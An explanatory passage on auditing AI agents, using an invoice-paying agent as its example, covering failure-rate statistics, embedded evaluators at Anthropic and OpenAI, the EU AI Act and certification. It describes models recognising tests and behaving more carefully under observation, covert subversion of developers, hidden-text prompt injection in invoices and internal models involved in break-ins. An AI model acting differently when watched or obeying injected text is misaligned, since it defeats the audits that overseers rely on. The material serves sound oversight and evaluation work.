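An agreement to share near misses depends on the software company's honesty, which the furniture maker cannot easily check. An audit would provide a check, because someone other than the team that built the agent would examine the system, its records or its operator against stated criteria. The AI Act does not require an audit of the invoice agent, and the provider of the recruitment agent will mostly assess itself. The most thorough outside examinations now under way are voluntary and cover the models that agents run on.

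### Procedures, tests and the record of use

An auditor can examine a company's procedures, an agent's behaviour in tests, or the agent's record in real use. A company may advertise any of these as "an audit", although it can do well in one and badly in another.

| | Procedures | Behaviour in tests | Record in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor receives | Inventory, list of changes, approval rules, training records | A test account with the live agent's model, tools and permissions | Logs, bank statements, approvals, complaints |
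| What the auditor does | Interviews staff and checks whether a sample of decisions followed the rules | Runs ordinary, difficult and hostile tasks and counts the failures | Traces payments from the bank statement to the log and back |
| What the auditor can conclude | Whether the company follows its own rules | How often this version fails under these conditions | What the agent did during the period |
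| What remains unknown | Whether the rules are good enough | How the agent behaves under other conditions | What it would do in a situation that has not yet come up |

An audit of the furniture maker's procedures might take its outside accountant an afternoon. The accountant would ask the software company for a dated list of the agent's tools and permissions and compare it with the furniture maker's record of reviews. If a tool for editing supplier records appeared on 3 November and nobody reviewed it, the furniture maker failed to follow its procedures, even if no money is missing. But if Ines Moreau, the head of accounts, had reviewed and approved the tool, the furniture maker would pass the audit even though its agent would be just as easy to defraud.

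To test the agent, the auditor would copy the ledger, connect the agent to a simulated bank and give it several hundred old invoices with known answers. Further runs would include PDFs with hidden instructions and a connection that drops just after the bank accepts a payment. The auditor should count wrong ledger entries, duplicate payments and payments to new accounts separately, since a single failure rate would give a 20-euro correction the same weight as a 4,800-euro theft.

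To check the record of use, the auditor would start from the bank statement, because a sample from the log would miss any payment the software never logged. The auditor would also visit the warehouse, because a payment can be fully logged and genuinely approved even if the boards it paid for never arrived.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and that the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

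(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A test with 300 clean runs is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. If each run is a single action and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, that could mean up to 100 bad actions a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that. The invoice agent handles about 50,000 invoices a year. To show that it gets no more than one a year wrong, an auditor would need 150,000 clean runs, or three years' worth of invoices.

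One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. The software company will want to fix the fault and retake the test, but passing on the same invoices would mainly show that the fix works on those invoices, so the auditor should use new ones.

Running 30 invoices ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent runs either. If the agent nearly always treats a given invoice the same way, the auditor has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the upper bound is closer to 10%.

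Repeating a test is still useful for measuring consistency. One agent might always fail on the same 3% of invoices, while another has a 3% chance of failing on any invoice. Both score 97% on a single try, so an auditor who ran each invoice only once would miss the difference. Over five tries, the first agent is right every time on 97% of invoices, and the second on 86% (0.97^5). The first agent's fault is easier to manage, because a clerk can take over the kind of invoice it misreads.

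The 3/n bound also assumes that the test invoices resemble real ones, but fraudsters don't choose their invoices at random. If hidden text works in 1% of attempts, someone who sends 100 such emails has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Records of real use give good evidence about routine errors but poor evidence about fraud, because perhaps only 20 of a year's 50,000 invoices are hostile. An agent that resisted all 20 could still have a failure rate of up to 14% against such attacks. An auditor can get more evidence by writing as many hostile PDFs as the budget allows.

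An auditor needs much less sampling to check a rule in ordinary software, such as the payment limit, than a rule in the model's instructions. Each safeguard the company moves from those instructions into the payment tool therefore leaves the auditor with less to estimate.

### Differences between the test and real use

Many published tests examine only the model, but an agent also depends on the software around it, often called a harness. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the harness's effect. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The developer's good test results for the model are therefore weak evidence that the invoice agent won't pay twice, since that depends largely on how the payment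 tool handles a lost confirmation. Solaiman added that assessing a complete agent is still expensive.

An audit also goes out of date. If the software company updates the model every six weeks, an annual audit covers one version and misses about eight later ones. The audit report should name the versions of the model, tools and permission policy that the auditor examined, and the company should repeat a short test after each change.

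Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The signs may be obvious, such as a supplier called "Test Supplier Ltd" or a ledger with eleven entries. If the model then behaves more carefully than usual, the auditor learns only how it behaves under observation. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that this "evaluation awareness" could soon make it hard for governments and outside evaluators to verify safety claims about loss of control. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

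Apollo Research wants evaluators to have white-box access, which means access to a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then use steering, in which they find the internal activity that accompanies the model's recognition of a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Only the model's developer can grant this access, so the furniture maker's accountant won't have it. The accountant can instead use a copy of the real ledger and genuine old invoices, and can plant a few hostile invoices in the live mailbox while the payment tool blocks any payment for them.

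It is unclear how much this problem affects routine bookkeeping, but it is a greater concern for powerful models that might behave well only until release. Mistaking a real system for a test can also be dangerous. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) summarises three objections to this practice: a model can do harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own monitors and procedures, and models may recognise the tests. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised to give evaluators employee-like access. According to Anthropic's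 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic began hosting six people from METR in October. They work in its offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, EconoTimes reports. METR also set out proposals that month for assessing companies' models and monitoring systems.

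OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will do. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It will get saved versions of the model from different stages of training, records of what the model did in training and tests, and records from the monitors that watch for misconduct. METR will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI intends a second METR assessment to test the monitors.

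Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, on terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, and it is probably better to regard it as technical help than as an audit.

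| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their full written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
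| Right to publish | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; statements by employees need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | One report, with nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
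| Explaining the limits | METR may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether it mattered | May explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | May report what access OpenAI refused and whether redactions mattered |

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter employees from reporting problems. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other staff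 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce's restriction on internal models is serious because the public report will omit the kind of model involved in the best-known incidents. OpenAI's internal models were responsible for the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal. An unredacted version of the report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is responsible for oversight, but outsiders won't be able to judge whether the committee responded properly to the findings.

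The rule about employees' statements is easier to defend. An employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information, and a careful auditor would want a second source anyway. But some facts are undocumented, such as a manager's instruction to ignore an alarm. In that case, OpenAI could keep the statement out of the report by declining to confirm it, and Apollo Research could disclose only the refusal.

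Two METR reports on Anthropic show how redaction works in practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

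Evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, so a company has more to remove. The extra redactions therefore don't show that the earlier terms were better. But readers of the second report have to trust METR's judgement more, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A list of the missing evidence helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust, though they still can't check the conclusion.

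An evaluator's independence depends partly on money. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs. METR says companies have given it model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. These benefits are modest compared with ordinary financial auditing, where the audited company pays the auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting scandal.

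An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes for a more complete assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, but OpenAI can decline. A law that guaranteed access would reduce this dependence. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

The pilots are also short. A six-week visit can establish whether OpenAI's tests are good, but not whether staff still take them seriously months later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It suggests starting with a company's monitoring of its internal agents, those agents' permissions, and the alignment of its models.

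### What the law requires

From December 2027, the recruitment agent will need a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider does this assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the agent meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Usually, nobody outside the company will have tested the agent, though a furniture maker that sees the mark might reasonably assume somebody had.

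EU law has long allowed makers of many ordinary products to assess their own compliance. Self-assessment costs less than an outside assessment, and the provider knows the system best. It works well when a detailed standard leaves little to interpretation, but most of the AI Act's requirements do not yet have such a standard. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that wide discretion for providers, and the industry's role in writing the standards, could weaken the constraints on agents.

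Outside scrutiny comes mainly from regulators, who have strong powers on paper. National market surveillance authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training and test data. If other checks have failed or proved insufficient, they can ask for the source code. EU product law also lets them inspect premises without notice. They can examine a system outside the high-risk class if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but a mistaken payment will rarely meet that condition.

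The invoice agent is therefore more likely to face a data-protection audit, which authorities can carry out under the GDPR whatever the agent's risk class. The GDPR also requires a company that processes personal data on another's behalf to agree by contract to audits by its customer or an auditor the customer appoints. The furniture maker can use such an audit to check who can read the sole traders' bank details in the software company's logs, but not to test whether the agent pays the right price for oak.

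The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. In 2025, before the Office gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026, the Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125. That figure included lawyers, economists, administrative assistants and people working on research and innovation policy, so the number who can test a frontier model is much smaller. METR and Apollo Research each needed six people to examine part of a single company's work.

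Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents requires deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide. They add that dividing authority between national regulators and the AI Office may delay action. The Office can use outside expertise, and METR already gives it technical assistance. But METR also depends on AI companies for access, and few other organisations have comparable experience. A regulator that relied on the same evaluators as the companies would have little basis for challenging those evaluators' conclusions.

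Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless it is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but developers influence that scarcity through the access and time they offer evaluators.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits should create steady work for auditors, and a legal duty gives auditors a stronger position than an invitation that a company can withdraw. However, the duty doesn't settle what a developer must achieve to pass.

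### Certification without an agreed pass mark

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards, but AI auditors often have no comparable standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that could be proved true or false, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good benchmark scores may only show that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

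A possible answer is to make companies write down claims that outsiders can test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around such claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI follows this approach, and one of the claims there is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. A single clear case would refute this claim, but confirming it is much harder because evaluators can search only some of the records and may not recognise every attempt. Claims make an assessment more precise, but they don't provide the methods that Cotra says are missing.

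Her objection has less force against audits of the invoice agent, because a bookkeeper can tell whether a payment was right. The furniture maker could agree on claims and pass marks with its auditor beforehand:

| Claim | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay more than 5,000 euros without approval | An engineer reads the rule and tries sums around the limit, including instalments | No exceptions |
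| It rarely obeys hidden text | 600 different hostile PDFs | No payment to a new account, for an upper bound of 0.5% |
| It rarely pays twice | 300 varied cases in which the bank connection drops | No duplicates, for an upper bound of 1% |
| It records invoices correctly | 1,000 old invoices that the software company has never seen | At most five errors, for an upper bound of about 1% |

These pass marks are business judgements. A bank might reject an agent that could obey one hostile PDF in 200, while the furniture maker might accept it because the payment tool blocks new accounts anyway. The company should set the marks before the test, because it may be tempted afterwards to accept seven errors too.

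Private certification is starting to fill the gap. An American startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, publishes AIUC-1, a standard written for AI agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society, and combines an outside audit of a company's controls with repeated technical tests. This suits agents better than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, because a company with excellent procedures could meet that standard even if its agent were unreliable.

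The startup also offers insurance for agents. An insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay for the damage, which gives it a reason to test carefully. But this incentive applies only to insured losses, and an agent that unfairly rejects job applicants may never lead to a claim. A young company also has a reason to certify many customers quickly. A buyer should ask how many test runs a certificate is based on, how many failed, and which version of the agent the testers used. Without the two counts, the buyer can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

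Standards for evaluators are also appearing. Transluce will use AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Such a standard can help readers compare how much freedom two evaluators had, but it doesn't set a pass mark for the model. Evaluation methods also vary, and Solaiman said that inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes. A furniture maker choosing between two certified agents may therefore be unable to tell which did better.

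### Agents with several owners

The accounting-software company may have thousands of customers and cannot let each one's accountant test its systems separately. Payroll companies have the same problem, so they commission one audit under an international standard, ISAE 3402, and give the report to their customers and their customers' auditors. A "type 1" report covers the design of the company's controls on a particular date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The report can also list the controls that customers must operate themselves. A type 2 report would suit the invoice agent well. The software company's auditor would cover the model, the tools and the logs, and the furniture maker would check its own list of approved suppliers and its clerk's approvals.

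This arrangement doesn't cover the timber merchant's agent, which belongs to somebody else. Suppose that agent resends any unpaid invoice after seven days under a new number, as its owner intended. The invoice agent recognises duplicates by invoice number, so it pays both invoices. Each agent could pass its own audit, because neither does anything wrong when tested alone. An auditor would have to run the two together to find the fault.

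A company that owned both agents could order such a test itself. A shared platform's rules could give one auditor access to every member's agent, with a duty of confidentiality to each member. No one has that authority on the open internet, where a regulator could examine one company's agent and find that the other half of the exchange took place in another country.

Even a platform with full authority couldn't test every combination. With 1,000 companies and one agent each, the number of pairs is:

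1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

The platform could instead test each new agent against a small set of standard partners, including one that resends invoices, one that replies late and one that tries to cheat. This would miss failures that involve three or more agents, or that appear only when hundreds of agents react to the same event. Reid and colleagues list evaluating multi-agent systems as one of the gaps in current methods.

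The furniture maker can still protect itself against some failures without auditing anyone else's agent. If its payment tool adds up the payments on each order and blocks any that would exceed the order's value, it will reject a second payment for the same boards, whatever number the merchant's agent puts on the invoice.
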